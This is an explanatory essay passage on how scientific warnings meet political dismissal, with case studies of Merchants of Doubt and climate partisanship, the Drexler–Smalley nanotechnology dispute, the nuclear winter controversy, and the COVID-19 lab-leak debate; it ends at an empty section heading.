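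Nierenberg chaired a 1983 report that played down global warming, six years before the first coordinated corporate campaign against carbon regulation that Oreskes and Conway could find. This timing supports their view that industry money cannot explain how the doubts began. It also means that the climate case was at first less manufactured than the tobacco case. Nierenberg's son and two co-authors dispute even the charge of bias, arguing that Nierenberg's views were in line with those of the other scientists on the panel.

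The book itself contains an example of political dismissal. It mentions that Laurence Kulp, a geochemist who wrote a report for the Reagan administration playing down acid rain, held conservative religious views and that colleagues called him a "theochemist". His religion had no bearing on the chemistry of rain. Ronald Doel agreed in the roundtable that the report was misleading, but pointed out that the nickname was three decades out of date by then and that Kulp had publicly attacked literal readings of the Bible.

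Private records can show whether a campaign's sponsors wanted an answer or a controversy, but in the tobacco case most of these took decades to appear, whereas conduct can be observed sooner. Scientists who honestly dissent usually work in the field, produce their own data and change their position when the evidence contradicts them. According to NYU's summary of *Merchants of Doubt*, the four physicists and their allies never contributed original research to support their objections. They also claimed expertise in fields as different as cancer and atmospheric chemistry, and always concluded that regulation could wait. But a well-funded campaign can pass some of these tests. The tobacco committee paid for real research, so an observer in 1955 who checked only whether the doubters were doing science would have concluded that they were.

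### Party leaders and the split over climate change

In a 1997 Gallup poll, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans said the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the figures were roughly three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans, and in 2021 they were 82% and 29%. The scientific evidence grew stronger throughout this period, so both figures should have risen if both parties had responded mainly to the evidence and trusted it equally.

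Political scientists attribute much of this to elite cues. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes how people who cannot assess climate science themselves use their party's position as a shortcut. When the news reports a leader's position, supporters adopt it because they trust the leader, and opponents may reject it because they don't. The parties can therefore move apart even if their supporters know nothing about climate science.

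An early sign came in the autumn of 1997, when the Clinton administration promoted action on global warming before the international climate talks in Kyoto. Jon Krosnick, Allyson Holbrook and Penny Visser surveyed Americans before and after the publicity. Overall opinion hardly changed, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans moved further apart. Surveys taken just before and after an event are much better evidence of a cue than the 24-year Gallup series, because over such a long period some people also switch parties. A climate sceptic who leaves the Democrats for the Republicans widens the gap between the parties without changing their views on climate.

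Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, separated the effect of cues from other sources of doubt. American conservatives are often sceptical of both climate change and evolution, but party leaders argue far more about the climate. If cues matter, conservatives who follow the news closely should absorb more of them and be more sceptical about the climate in particular. As expected, exposure to news was perhaps the strongest predictor of conservatives' doubts about climate change, but it had no influence on their doubts about evolution. Tesler's comparisons across periods and countries, and an experiment, also indicated that opinion on global warming depends on how common such cues are.

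Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, argued that Democrats contributed more to Republican voters' doubts about climate change than Republican politicians or the think tanks in Oreskes and Conway's book did. They combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 and by quarter from 2001, up to 2014. They also used a computer analysis of news coverage to track possible causes of scepticism over the same years. Changes in scepticism, including among Republicans, were associated with cues from party leaders, and the link was strongest for cues from Democrats.

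Merkley and Stecula argue that Republicans heard prominent Democrats warn about the climate and call for action, and concluded that climate change was a Democratic cause. This backlash, as they call it, could have happened even if no Republican had heard an argument against the science.

Two trends that move together may share a cause. A climate bill in Congress, for example, would put more Democrats on the news and also give conservatives a reason to dislike the subject. Merkley and Stecula therefore added an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans saw cues from the parties, and they present its results as further evidence that the cues themselves change opinion. The participants came from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, so they were not a representative sample, and reading one message in a survey is very different from following the news for years.

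Merkley and Stecula also challenged the usual account of denial campaigns. In an argument summarised in *Debate*, from the Breakthrough Institute, a California think tank, they wrote that there is "relatively little evidence" that the misinformation campaign directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way. In a longer essay for the institute, they added that even mainstream conservative outlets had a mixed record, and that the messages Republicans encountered about climate change were overwhelmingly warnings, delivered by politicians they opposed.

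The physicists Oreskes and Conway describe had access to the White House and to newspaper editors, and they did not need to reach voters directly if they could persuade the politicians whom voters follow. A campaign could therefore have shaped Republican leaders' positions while leaving little trace in the news that ordinary Republicans saw. Merkley and Stecula's evidence counts against the idea that propaganda converted the public, but it does much less to explain why Republican politicians were willing to oppose climate policy.

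If the backlash account is right, a warning can become partisan because one party believes it. Sympathetic politicians cannot pass a law without speaking in favour of it, but doing so may lose them support in the other party.

An observer who suspects that cues from political elites are shifting opinion can look at who changes their mind as well as when. If so, the people who pay most attention to politics should shift the most, and people in countries whose parties agree should shift less. Disagreement that comes from the science itself should divide researchers too, and it should narrow as evidence accumulates. These are patterns across groups, so an observer can't use them to determine whether a particular Republican's doubts came from political elites.

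### Nanotechnology and the boundary of science

Scientists can also dismiss a warning by treating it as unscientific. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn coined the term "boundary work" for efforts by scientists or institutions to mark some claims or people as outside science. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, Gieryn (1983) asked what scientists gain by drawing this line, whereas philosophers had long looked for a rule that separates science from everything else. He found that drawing it gave scientists authority and jobs, helped them deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protected them from political interference.

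Gieryn showed that scientists draw the line between science and non-science differently depending on their opponent. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed that science was practical and based on observation when he contrasted it with religion, but that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake when he contrasted it with engineering. Both descriptions were fair, but he used neither as a fixed standard.

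Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of atoms and molecules, is a modern example. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers", tiny machines that would build almost anything by putting molecules in place one at a time. He expected enormous benefits, but warned that assemblers able to copy themselves could escape control and consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". In April 2000 Bill Joy, a prominent computer scientist, brought dangers of this kind to a wide audience in *Wired* magazine. That same year the US government was launching its National Nanotechnology Initiative, whose best-known scientific advocate was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules.

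Smalley argued that Drexler's machines were impossible. The case appeared first in *Scientific American* in September 2001 and then in an exchange of letters with Drexler in *Chemical & Engineering News* in December 2003. It began with two objections to a machine that moves atoms about with tiny fingers:

- **Fat fingers.** A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, and controlling all of them would take many fingers. The fingers are themselves made of atoms, so they would not all fit into the space where the reaction happens.
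- **Sticky fingers.** Atoms bond with one another. A finger that picked up an atom would often be unable to let go of it in the right place.

Drexler replied that no assembler needed such fingers. An assembler would hold reactive molecules and bring them together in the right position, and living cells already contain molecular machines, such as ribosomes, that build proteins to order. Smalley answered that cell machinery works in water and cannot make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also argued that without something like an enzyme to guide the reaction, pushing two molecules together would not reliably produce the intended bond. Drexler maintained that a machine could control reactions by position alone, without water or enzymes.

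This was a technical dispute that calculation and experiment could advance. Smalley's original objections were weak against Drexler's actual design, which did not use fingers on single atoms. His later point about guiding reactions was harder to answer, since no one had demonstrated a general way to do it. The New Atlantis, in an article sympathetic to Drexler, went further and stated that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since their first rigorous presentation in 1992. But the burden of proof was largely Drexler's, because a design nobody has refuted may still fail when someone tries to build it.

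Smalley's last letter made a different complaint. He had spoken to schoolchildren and found many of them worried about self-replicating robots, and he told Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." Some fear is appropriate if such robots are possible, so whether the children were frightened for nothing depends on the chemistry, and the complaint provides no evidence about that.

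The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, attributes Smalley's position to politics, saying he feared that the alarm after Joy's article would threaten government funding and set out to dismiss the concern. The sequence of events fits, and Smalley did have a stake in the programme. But this explanation addresses his motives and doesn't answer his technical objections, known as "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers". Technical criticism of Drexler also began before there was a national programme to protect. A printed debate in 1990 among Simson Garfinkel, Drexler and Levy opened with Garfinkel, a journalist who had studied chemistry, disputing the technical details.

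Institutions' actions give stronger evidence of boundary work. *Bounding an emerging technology* (Kaplan and Radin, 2011) treats the exchange of letters as part of a struggle over whose research counted as nanotechnology, with funding, legislation and public support at stake. Mark Modzelewski, who led the industry's lobby group, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies". An early version of Congress's 2003 bill to fund the field called for a study of whether molecular manufacturing, Drexler's proposal, was feasible. The final law instead called for a study of molecular self-assembly, in which molecules arrange themselves without any machine to place them.

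Supporters of the programme did not apply the same caution to promises, and seem to have accepted speculation as long as it was optimistic. According to The New Atlantis, politicians who voted for the money were thinking of molecular manufacturing, not the stain-resistant trousers the industry was actually making. Reason's *The Smaller the Better* opens with an enthusiast other than Drexler or Smalley predicting that nanotechnology would transform every part of the economy and personal life.

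That double standard is the best sign of boundary work. Scientists who reject an idea on technical grounds apply the same test to ideas they like, and they usually have little to fear from a study of the question. Critics who are protecting a boundary tend to rely on labels such as "science fiction" and on decisions about funding and panel places. The sign is not conclusive, because every funding body rejects ideas it thinks are unlikely to work, and most of those rejections are ordinary judgement.

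In 2004 Drexler weakened his original warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, so an accidental runaway was unlikely, although someone might still build such machines deliberately. In 2006 a National Research Council committee finally examined the feasibility of Drexler's proposal, as part of the study that Congress had ordered. The committee concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing systems could do, and recommended funding experiments to find out.

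## What happened to the nuclear winter warning?

Nuclear winter is a prolonged cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities blocked out the sun. American scientists first warned of it in 1983, when the United States and the Soviet Union together had close to 50,000 nuclear weapons. The obvious remedy was to have far fewer. A large peace movement was already demanding a freeze on nuclear weapons, and the Reagan administration opposed it, so both sides had political reasons to care whether the warning was true. Both sides also made scientific arguments, which researchers have since had forty years to test.

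### From smoke to cold

The idea of nuclear winter came out of research on ozone damage. In 1982 the Swedish environmental journal *Ambio* was preparing an issue on nuclear war and asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to cover damage to the ozone layer. Crutzen and a colleague, John Birks, found that the damage would be smaller than people had feared, because the superpowers were replacing their largest bombs with smaller ones. According to Brian Martin, a social scientist who studied the controversy in 1988, they then happened to think about smoke from the fires that nuclear explosions would start. Quick calculations showed that the smoke could turn noon into twilight, but they did not estimate how cold it would get.

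Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, a review from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describe the steps from war to cooling:

1. Heat from the explosions sets cities on fire, as do broken gas lines and electrical sparks.
2. Burning buildings, oil and plastics give off sooty smoke. Soot absorbs sunlight, whereas ordinary dust mostly scatters it.
3. Hot air carries the smoke upwards. It rises furthest if the fires merge into a firestorm, which has one central column of rising air and pulls in wind from every side. Sunlight then heats the soot and lifts it higher.
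4. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks. Soot that reaches the stratosphere, above the rain, can stay for years and spread around the world.
5. The soot absorbs sunlight high up, so less of it reaches the ground. The ground keeps losing heat to space, and cools.

Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan estimated the cooling in *Nuclear winter*, which *Science* published on 23 December 1983. Some of them had studied a dust storm that covered Mars in 1971, when the dusty air warmed and the surface cooled. To estimate the smoke from a war, they multiplied the area set on fire by the flammable material per unit of area, the share of it that would burn, and the share of that burnt material that would become smoke. None of these four numbers was well known. If each was double its true value, the smoke estimate was sixteen times the true amount.

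The baseline scenario was a war with 10,400 explosions and a total yield of 5,000 megatons, equivalent to 5 billion tons of TNT. About a fifth of the yield fell on urban or industrial targets. In simulated wars of roughly this size, daylight fell to a few percent of normal and temperatures on land fell to between −15°C and −25°C. A scenario with only 100 megatons, in 1,000 explosions over cities, was almost as cold.

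A war with a fiftieth of the baseline war's explosive power could do nearly as much to the climate. Howard Maccabee, a cancer physician with a doctorate in nuclear engineering and medical physics, explained why in Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985). Most of the cooling came from burning cities, and the baseline war had only about twice as many explosions over cities as the small one. The five scientists had also assumed twice as much combustible material in the small war.

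The amount of light that gets through smoke falls exponentially as the smoke thickens. If a layer of smoke lets through 2% of sunlight, half as much smoke lets through 14% and a tenth as much lets through 68%, assuming the smoke only absorbs light. Maccabee cited weapons experts who thought the five scientists had overestimated the amount of smoke tenfold. If they were right, the smoke would make the season after the war gloomy but not deadly.

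### Publicity before publication

Most Americans heard about nuclear winter before the paper came out. Sagan, an astronomer famous for the television series *Cosmos*, described it on 30 October 1983 in *Parade*, a magazine that came with Sunday newspapers. He wrote in *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan, 1983) that the threshold for it was "very low" and that human extinction seemed a real possibility. A two-day conference in Washington began the next day. According to Reason, its organisers had hired a public relations firm in April, and the campaign cost $100,000.

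Critics later accused the scientists of avoiding peer review. The accusation was mostly unfair, since almost 100 scientists had discussed the findings at a meeting in April and *Science* had accepted the paper. But readers of *Parade* had no published paper to check, and the article gave them much more confidence in the result than the calculation justified.

Sagan also drew the political conclusion himself, in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in *Foreign Affairs*. Sagan (1983) called it "apparently inescapable" that the superpowers must cut their arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time, below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. He put that level at between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

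Politics nearly stopped this work from being published. Toon, Ackerman and Pollack worked at NASA's Ames Research Center, under its director, Clarence Syvertson. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* cites a Sagan biographer who says Syvertson was apparently terrified of antagonising the Reagan administration. Pollack called Sagan, who persuaded Syvertson to drop his objections. The article gives no sign that the White House had threatened anyone, only that Syvertson was afraid of what it might do. A less famous group of scientists might not have persuaded him.

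### Attacks on the science and the scientists

Maccabee called nuclear winter the latest "political misuse of science" and listed it with earlier environmental warnings that he thought were exaggerated. Here he was objecting to the warning's supporters, but most of his article was about evidence. Although he called the study brilliant, he argued that the oceans would keep the land warmer, rain would remove much of the smoke, gaps in the smoke would let light through, and firestorms were unlikely.

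Maccabee's politics do not fit solution aversion very well. He had led Doctors for Disaster Preparedness, and he favoured civil defence, accurate weapons aimed at military targets, and Reagan's planned missile shield. He thought nuclear winter was improbable, even though he argued that, if real, it strengthened the case for all three. Reagan also used nuclear winter to justify the missile shield.

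Russell Seitz, an associate of a Harvard research centre (not the physicist Frederick Seitz, who co-founded the Marshall Institute), made a more political attack. His article in *The National Interest* presented the theory as the work of people who wanted to help the peace movement. A version for the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), declared the theory dead. Seitz also made technical criticisms and quoted scathing remarks from famous physicists.

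Martin wrote to the physicists to check the remarks Seitz had quoted. Jonathan Katz confirmed his, but Freeman Dyson did not believe he had said the words attributed to him, and Richard Feynman could not remember. Victor Weisskopf, whom Seitz had quoted as calling the science "terrible", thought he might have said "unreliable". He also considered nuclear winter plausible but unproven.

The five scientists defended their peer review and pointed to other studies that supported them, but they also attacked Seitz's credentials. Turco described him as a stock investment consultant who was dabbling in atmospheric physics and had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed scientific work. Martin found that Seitz had a faculty appointment at Harvard at the time and had been the main author of peer-reviewed work. Turco's claims about Seitz's career would not have answered the criticisms even if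 they had been true. The attack on Seitz's credentials was political dismissal by people giving a warning, and a clear case of boundary work.

Some harsh critics had no stake in nuclear strategy. According to *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on Russell Seitz's own blog, the climate scientist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* in 1986 that nuclear winter was notorious for a lack of scientific integrity. The Marshall Institute's criticism is closer to the manufactured doubt of the tobacco campaign, because the institute existed to defend the missile shield.

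### Two burdens of proof

Martin's main argument was that the two sides were trying to prove different things. The scientists who gave the warning wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, and Martin found that they had made several choices that favoured the worst case:

- **The small war.** The 100-megaton scenario required 1,000 bombs on a large number of cities of just the right size. A realistic military attack with 100 megatons would burn relatively few cities.
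- **The threshold.** A sharp line between safe and unsafe arsenals was convenient for arguing that governments should get below it. Later researchers rejected or qualified the idea.
- **The oceans.** The paper's text acknowledged that oceans would moderate the cold, but the abstract and tables highlighted the extreme results for land.
- **Extinction.** Paul Ehrlich and 19 co-authors wrote a companion paper on the biological effects. They raised the possibility of human extinction in the summary and conclusion without discussing it in between. Martin asked how everyone would die in Tasmania, a southern island with hydroelectric power and a great many sheep.

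The critics wanted to know the most likely outcome, and expected the other side to prove it with near-certainty. They pointed to uncertainties but built no models of their own, so they never had to defend an estimate. Some of their arguments were also weak. Maccabee, for example, compared the smoke to the roughly 200 million tons of particles that the volcano Tambora threw into the stratosphere in 1815, which cooled the northern hemisphere by less than 1°C. But volcanic dust absorbs much less sunlight than soot.

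People can disagree in this way, and suspect each other of bias, even when they agree about the evidence. Suppose two people both think there is a 20% chance that a large nuclear war would cause a severe winter. One calls for action because scientists can't rule it out, while the other waits for more research because it isn't the most likely result.

Sagan appealed both to precaution and to a high standard of evidence. In *Parade*, he asked whether it was really conservative, with billions of lives at stake, to assume that the results would be milder than calculated. In *Foreign Affairs*, he wrote that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims, and Seitz quoted that line back to him at the top of his own article. The two positions are compatible, since a person can want strong evidence before calling a disaster likely and still take precautions against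 one that is only possible. How far to go depends on how much harm the precautions might do. Sagan's opponents thought that deep cuts in nuclear weapons could be very dangerous, because a weaker deterrent might make war more likely.

### "Nuclear autumn"

The original model had only one dimension, height. It could not represent coastlines or winds, and it spread the smoke evenly over the whole hemisphere from the first day. Three-dimensional models soon gave less extreme results, partly because they included the heat stored in the oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had worked on some of these models, proposed "nuclear autumn" as a better name. They did not accept that the less extreme results refuted the basic idea.

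The original five disagreed about how much had changed. *Climate and Smoke*, a 1990 review by Turco, Toon and colleagues, argued that the corrections had largely cancelled out and that the predicted effects had changed only slightly.

Later estimates were lower, however. According to Reason, the baseline war modeled in 1983 brought the northern hemisphere to −23°C after three weeks, more than 35 degrees below the usual average. Scouras and colleagues report that improved models in the early 1990s showed land cooling by 10 to 20 degrees. A more recent study of a Cold War-scale war found that the whole world, oceans included, would cool by 7 to 8 degrees for years and that precipitation would drop by 45%. These figures are not directly comparable, because land cools more than the world as a whole. But "autumn" understates the cooling in the most recent study, since the world was only about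 6 degrees colder at the height of the last ice age.

### The Pentagon's answer

Congress ordered the Defense Department to assess the science and its implications for policy. In *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate*, Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger (1985) accepted the basic physical picture but told Congress that nobody could predict the size of the effect, even roughly. For example, one new analysis of wildfires outside cities had found 30 to 300 times less smoke than the 1983 paper assumed for such fires. Weinberger described the limits of the one-dimensional model at length, but added that he did not mean this as criticism of a useful research tool.

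Weinberger said that US policy would be sound even if nuclear winter proved very severe. He recalled that scientists had raised other global effects of nuclear war before, and that the government had reached the same conclusion about its policy each time. In his view, the United States had to prevent nuclear war and needed a strong deterrent to do so.

Weinberger rejected the proposed remedy without denying the hazard, so this was not political dismissal. But if the policy would be right no matter how severe the effect was, further research could hardly change it.

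Government records suggest that officials also took the physics seriously in private. According to Portside, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, had written an internal study of the cooling by August 1983, before Sagan's article. The National Security Archive (2022) describes a February 1984 Defense Nuclear Agency briefing that warned of "atmospheric trauma" and a 1988 interagency study that projected severe disruption of food supplies. The Defense Department also paid for a National Academy of Sciences study, which found the theory plausible but very uncertain, as the GAO, Congress's auditor, noted in 1986.

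A consulting firm warned the Pentagon that its plans to evacuate cities might not improve people's long-term chances of survival. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Warns Pentagon of Perils of a Nuclear Winter* revealed this in 1985 after a freedom of information request. None of these records contradicts what Weinberger told Congress, so they are not evidence that officials publicly denied a hazard they privately believed in.

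### The revival and the Los Alamos result

Research almost stopped after the Cold War and resumed in 2007, when scientists including Toon and Turco modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They found that the smoke from explosions totalling little more than one megaton could cool the world by 1.25 degrees for years and reduce rain and snow by 10%. Several later studies had similar results.

In 2018 a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the same war as a 2014 study, using the same climate model. The 2014 study had found up to 1.6 degrees of cooling, but none of the Los Alamos simulations produced a nuclear winter. The two teams disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, which depends on how much fuel a city contains and whether a firestorm forms. Three researchers, including some from the 2014 team, replied that the fire Los Alamos had modelled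 was not typical of an attack on a crowded city.

In this dispute, at least, a laboratory's interests were a poor guide to its results. Los Alamos does have an interest in nuclear weapons, and a group called Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons paid for one of the studies that found serious cooling. But the Livermore laboratory has the same kind of interest as Los Alamos, and in 2020 its researchers found a larger effect than Los Alamos had, although a shorter-lived one than in the 2014 study.

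Congress later ordered a new assessment, which the National Academies released in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee found that many earlier studies had assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. It proposed four scenarios for future studies, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads. It did no modelling of its own and did not predict the climate effects of any particular war.

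The committee concluded that uncertainty builds up at every step from explosion to famine, and is relatively large for fires, their smoke, and how people and societies would respond. It called for a coordinated programme to compare models. Weinberger had stressed the uncertainty about fires forty years earlier, and it is also why the 2014 and Los Alamos studies disagree.

### Why official interest faded

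Scouras and colleagues think the end of the Cold War was the main reason governments lost interest. A large nuclear war seemed much less likely, and both sides were cutting their arsenals. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because official interest has barely recovered even though the risk of nuclear war has since grown again.

They give three other reasons. Near-total disarmament was the only sure remedy, and most officials considered it impractical or even dangerous. The science remained uncertain, which made it easy to set aside. The mixture of science and advocacy, which they trace to the *Parade* article, also gave some officials an excuse to ignore the findings. Only the last reason is clearly about who gave the warning. Disarmament would have been just as hard to accept from someone less political than Sagan.

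### The three questions applied

People rejected the warning for political reasons, but rarely for those alone. Seitz attacked the scientists' motives but also made technical points. Maccabee disliked the warning's supporters, but he was right that the model neglected the oceans. The Pentagon mostly accepted the physics but rejected the proposed remedy.

Scouras and colleagues found that experts' positions on nuclear winter closely match their positions on nuclear weapons. Experts may interpret the science according to their politics, but they may also base their views on weapons on the science, since anyone who thinks a war would starve billions has a good reason to want fewer weapons. Martin provides some evidence that their outlook came first. Ehrlich had warned of environmental disaster for years, while several critics, including the physicist Fred Singer and the editor of *Nature*, John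 Maddox, had already disputed such warnings.

The warning was partly right. The mechanism has survived forty years of criticism, and most studies still find that a large nuclear war would seriously harm the climate. But the original temperature estimates were too low, and neither the 100-megaton threshold nor the talk of extinction was well supported. On present evidence, nuclear winter is not a false alarm, though Sagan described it with far too much certainty. How severe it would be is still unknown, especially after a smaller war.

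The rejection probably made little difference to nuclear arsenals. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence of an effect on arms reductions, and concluded that the whole debate had "essentially no policy impact". Even if every critic had accepted the 1983 paper, the Pentagon could still have used Weinberger's argument for a strong deterrent. Some of the scientists believe their warning helped end the arms race, and Smithsonian magazine reports that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev named Sagan as a major influence when he met Reagan in 1988. But Gorbachev had diplomatic reasons to praise an American critic of the arms race.

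Research may have suffered more. Scientists published almost nothing important on nuclear winter between 1994 and 2006, when they could have been studying how modern cities burn. The political fight may have lengthened that gap, but the Soviet Union collapsed at nearly the same time, and nobody has found a way to separate the two effects.

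## What does the dispute over a laboratory origin of COVID-19 show?

Political hostility to the warnings about climate change and nuclear winter came mostly from the right, but suspicion of the idea that COVID-19 had a laboratory origin came mostly from the left. Republican politicians were the best-known people to suggest that the virus might have escaped from a Chinese laboratory. In early 2020, scientists and journalists called the idea a conspiracy theory before anyone had enough evidence to rule it out. Most of the evidence gathered since then points to an animal market.

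### Several hypotheses under one name

Doctors recorded the first cases of COVID-19 in Wuhan, a Chinese city of some 11 million people. Most specialists think that the virus, SARS-CoV-2, had a natural origin, or "zoonosis", meaning that an infected animal passed it to a person. The rival "lab leak" hypothesis usually concerns the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which worked on bat coronaviruses. It can refer to several different accidents, and Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024), a study by a forecasting company, lists three:

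- a laboratory worker caught a natural coronavirus;
- researchers caught a natural coronavirus during fieldwork;
- a laboratory worker caught a coronavirus that scientists had engineered.

Deliberate release is a separate and more extreme claim. Evidence against one version may not weaken another. For example, a genome with no trace of engineering counts against the third accident but has little bearing on the first two.

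The hypothesis that COVID-19 came from a laboratory bears on a claim about future risk, that research accidents can start pandemics. The related SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, though none of these escapes led to a large outbreak. If COVID-19 began the same way, the case for stricter controls on research is much stronger. Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, asked 168 experts what they would conclude if someone proved that an accident had caused the pandemic. About three-quarters said they would change their views on how to prevent the first human infection in future, and 42% said they would think it more likely that research would cause the next pandemic.

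### The Lancet letter

On 19 February 2020 the medical journal *The Lancet* published a letter by 27 scientists, *Statement in support of the scientists, public health professionals, and medical professionals* (2020). They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". As evidence, they cited genome studies that had concluded the virus came from wildlife. But a wild virus could have reached people through a laboratory that had collected it, so the studies could not rule out an accident.

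The Lancet letter did not specify which theories it was condemning. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN reported it the same day under the headline *Coronavirus 'bioweapon theory' is bogus, say 27 experts in Lancet* (2020). A reader could easily have concluded that scientists had refuted both the bioweapon theory and the possibility of an accident.

The signatories declared no competing interests. One of them, Peter Daszak, had organised the letter and was president of EcoHealth Alliance, an American nonprofit that studied bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan institute. U.S. Right to Know (2021), an advocacy group for more openness about the pandemic's origin, published the email in which EcoHealth circulated a draft on 6 February and complained of rumours "specifically targeting scientists with whom we've collaborated for many years". According to U.S. Right to Know's *EcoHealth Alliance orchestrated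 key scientists' statement on "natural origin" of SARS-CoV-2*, Daszak wanted to avoid "the appearance of a political statement". Linda Saif, one of the scientists consulted, asked whether the letter should include a sentence or two on why the virus had not come from a laboratory. The published version had no references on that question.

*The Lancet* printed a fuller account of Daszak's interests in June 2021, sixteen months after publishing the letter he signed. Readers should have had it from the start, because a defense of one's own research partners deserves less weight than a defense by outsiders. The letter's worse fault was boundary work, in that it treated the question of a laboratory origin as outside science without answering it.

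### Tom Cotton, Donald Trump and the press

Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, raised the possibility of a laboratory origin on Fox News that month. ChemDiv's *Scientists 'strongly condemn' rumors and conspiracy theories about origin of coronavirus outbreak*, a repost of a news story from the time, quotes him: "We don't have evidence that this disease originated there". He added that China had been dishonest from the beginning and that people needed "to at least ask the question". The *Washington Post* reported in a headline that Cotton was repeating a conspiracy theory that experts had already debunked.

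The experts quoted in the press had mainly rejected the idea that China had engineered the virus as a weapon. Cotton did not make that claim in this remark. He asked for evidence, and a request cannot be debunked. He too was judging a claim by its source, since he distrusted China's account because of its record. That was a reasonable ground for asking, but China's secrecy is weak evidence of a leak because its government is secretive about many things.

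At the end of April 2020, Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence in a laboratory origin, but he did not reveal it. According to NPR's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026), the government stopped funding EcoHealth's project in China at about the same time. Trump was then blaming China for the pandemic, while critics blamed his own response. The critics therefore had good reason to discount his claim about secret evidence, but no reason to become more confident that the laboratory was safe.

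Some scientists seem to have kept quiet about a possible laboratory accident because of Trump. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist who argued early on for taking that possibility seriously, told NBC News in 2021 that researchers had been afraid of being associated with him or of becoming a tool for racists. This is only one account, and Chan had a side in the dispute. But it directly describes political dismissal, and Trump's statements would have been an elite cue for Democrats as well as Republicans.

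### The 2021 letter in Science

On 14 May 2021, *Science* published a letter from 18 scientists, including Chan and the virologist Jesse Bloom. They argued that a laboratory accident and a natural origin both remained viable, and that a joint study by China and the World Health Organization (WHO) had not considered them evenly. The study had called a laboratory incident extremely unlikely.

Opinion in the press and government shifted within weeks. President Joe Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to report on the origin within 90 days. Facebook stopped removing posts that claimed people had made the virus. The *Washington Post* corrected its headline about Cotton and acknowledged that nobody had determined the virus's origin in 2020 or since.

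No decisive evidence about the virus had appeared in the meantime, but Trump had left office and scientists with strong reputations were now raising the question. This suggests that who raised it had mattered a great deal. But an accident had also become somewhat more plausible than it had seemed in February 2020, because researchers had found no infected animals after more than a year, whereas they had found some within months of the SARS outbreak. China had also given the WHO's investigators only limited data, which made an accident more plausible too.

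### The evidence for the market

Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Arizona, also signed the letter in *Science*. He then helped lead the research that most strongly supports a natural origin. NPR's *Animal spillover?* (2026) describes two 2022 studies of where the earliest known patients had lived. Their homes were clustered around a Wuhan market that sold live animals, with no similar cluster around the laboratory. Even patients with no known link to the market had lived clustered around it. A 2024 study in *Cell* found genetic traces of the virus and of susceptible wild animals in the same part of the market.

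Worobey told NPR that if the virus had come from a laboratory, the chance of such a pattern arising by coincidence was 1 in 10,000. This calculation depends on the list of early cases. If doctors found cases near the market because they were looking there, the pattern is weaker evidence than it seems. The papers that Good Judgment's forecasters considered included one arguing that statistics had not proved that the market was the early epicentre.

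Nobody has found an animal from the market that carried the virus, and the best chance to find one passed quickly. As FactCheck.org explained in *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025), the authorities soon shut the market down and mostly tested species unlikely to have been the source. China has shown little interest in searching further and insists that the virus came from abroad.

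Supporters of a laboratory origin make several other points, and FactCheck.org gives the usual replies:

- **The location.** It seems an unlikely coincidence that the pandemic began in a city with a major coronavirus laboratory. But Wuhan is also a hub of the wildlife trade, and a virus is more likely to spread from a crowded city than from a village, where an outbreak could fizzle out.
- **The furin cleavage site.** This short sequence helps the virus to enter cells, and no other known SARS-related coronavirus has one. More distant coronaviruses do, so it is unusual but could have evolved naturally.
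- **Sick laboratory workers.** Some of the Wuhan institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019. US intelligence agencies concluded in 2023 that this supported neither hypothesis, because several diseases could explain the symptoms and some did not fit COVID-19.

Nearly all the agencies also agreed that nobody had genetically engineered the virus. The remaining laboratory explanation is an accident with a virus that the institute had collected, but there is no evidence that it had one similar enough to become SARS-CoV-2. Outsiders have not seen the institute's full records, which could strengthen or overturn that point.

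### What experts and forecasters believe

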